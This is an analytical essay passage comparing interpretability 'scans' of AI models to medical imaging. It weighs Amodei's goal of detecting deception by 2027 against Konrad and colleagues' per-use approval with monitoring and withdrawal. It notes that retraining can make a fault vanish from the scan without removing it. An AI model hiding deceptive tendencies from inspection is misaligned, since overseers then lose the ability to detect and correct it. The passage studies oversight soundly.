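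In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for using inspection to diagnose problems in models. He hoped researchers would eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan, with a high chance of revealing tendencies such as deception, and he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He compared the process to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether it is working.

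Detecting most faults is a reasonable target. If a scan caught 80% of them, with no false alarms, a clean result would lower a 10% risk to about 2%. The medical comparison is weakest at the second scan, after treatment. A drug acts on the disease and not on its appearance in the scanner, so a tumour that looks smaller usually is smaller. Retraining a network can change what the scan shows without removing the fault. Doctors also know how to read a scan because they have followed many patients until they recovered or died, while network inspectors have few outcomes to learn from. The diagnostic would be most convincing if the developer kept some of its scans out of the training process and tested them on many kinds of planted faults.

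Konrad and colleagues object to making any such scan the condition for using a model. They accept that internal evidence is valuable, but call the demand that it be decisive the "open-box fallacy". A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain works. It relies on her training and supervised practice, monitors her results, and can withdraw her permission. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for each use of an AI system, with six requirements that include monitoring, a named person or organisation responsible, and a way to withdraw approval. Failing any one requirement blocks approval, however well the system does on the rest.

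Approving each use separately is a good way to deal with the lack of an agreed definition of a fault, because a hospital can define a wrong diagnosis more easily than anyone can define a bad network. Monitoring also works well in hospitals, because wrong diagnoses are common enough to count and are usually discovered, but it is often missing in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

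This argument is weaker for rare and very large harms, which are not its main subject. A hospital that suspends a surgeon after a few bad operations has limited the damage to her own patients. But if thousands of copies of a network share a fault that appears only once, there may be no early failures to learn from, and the only warning may come from testing the network's internals or behavior beforehand.
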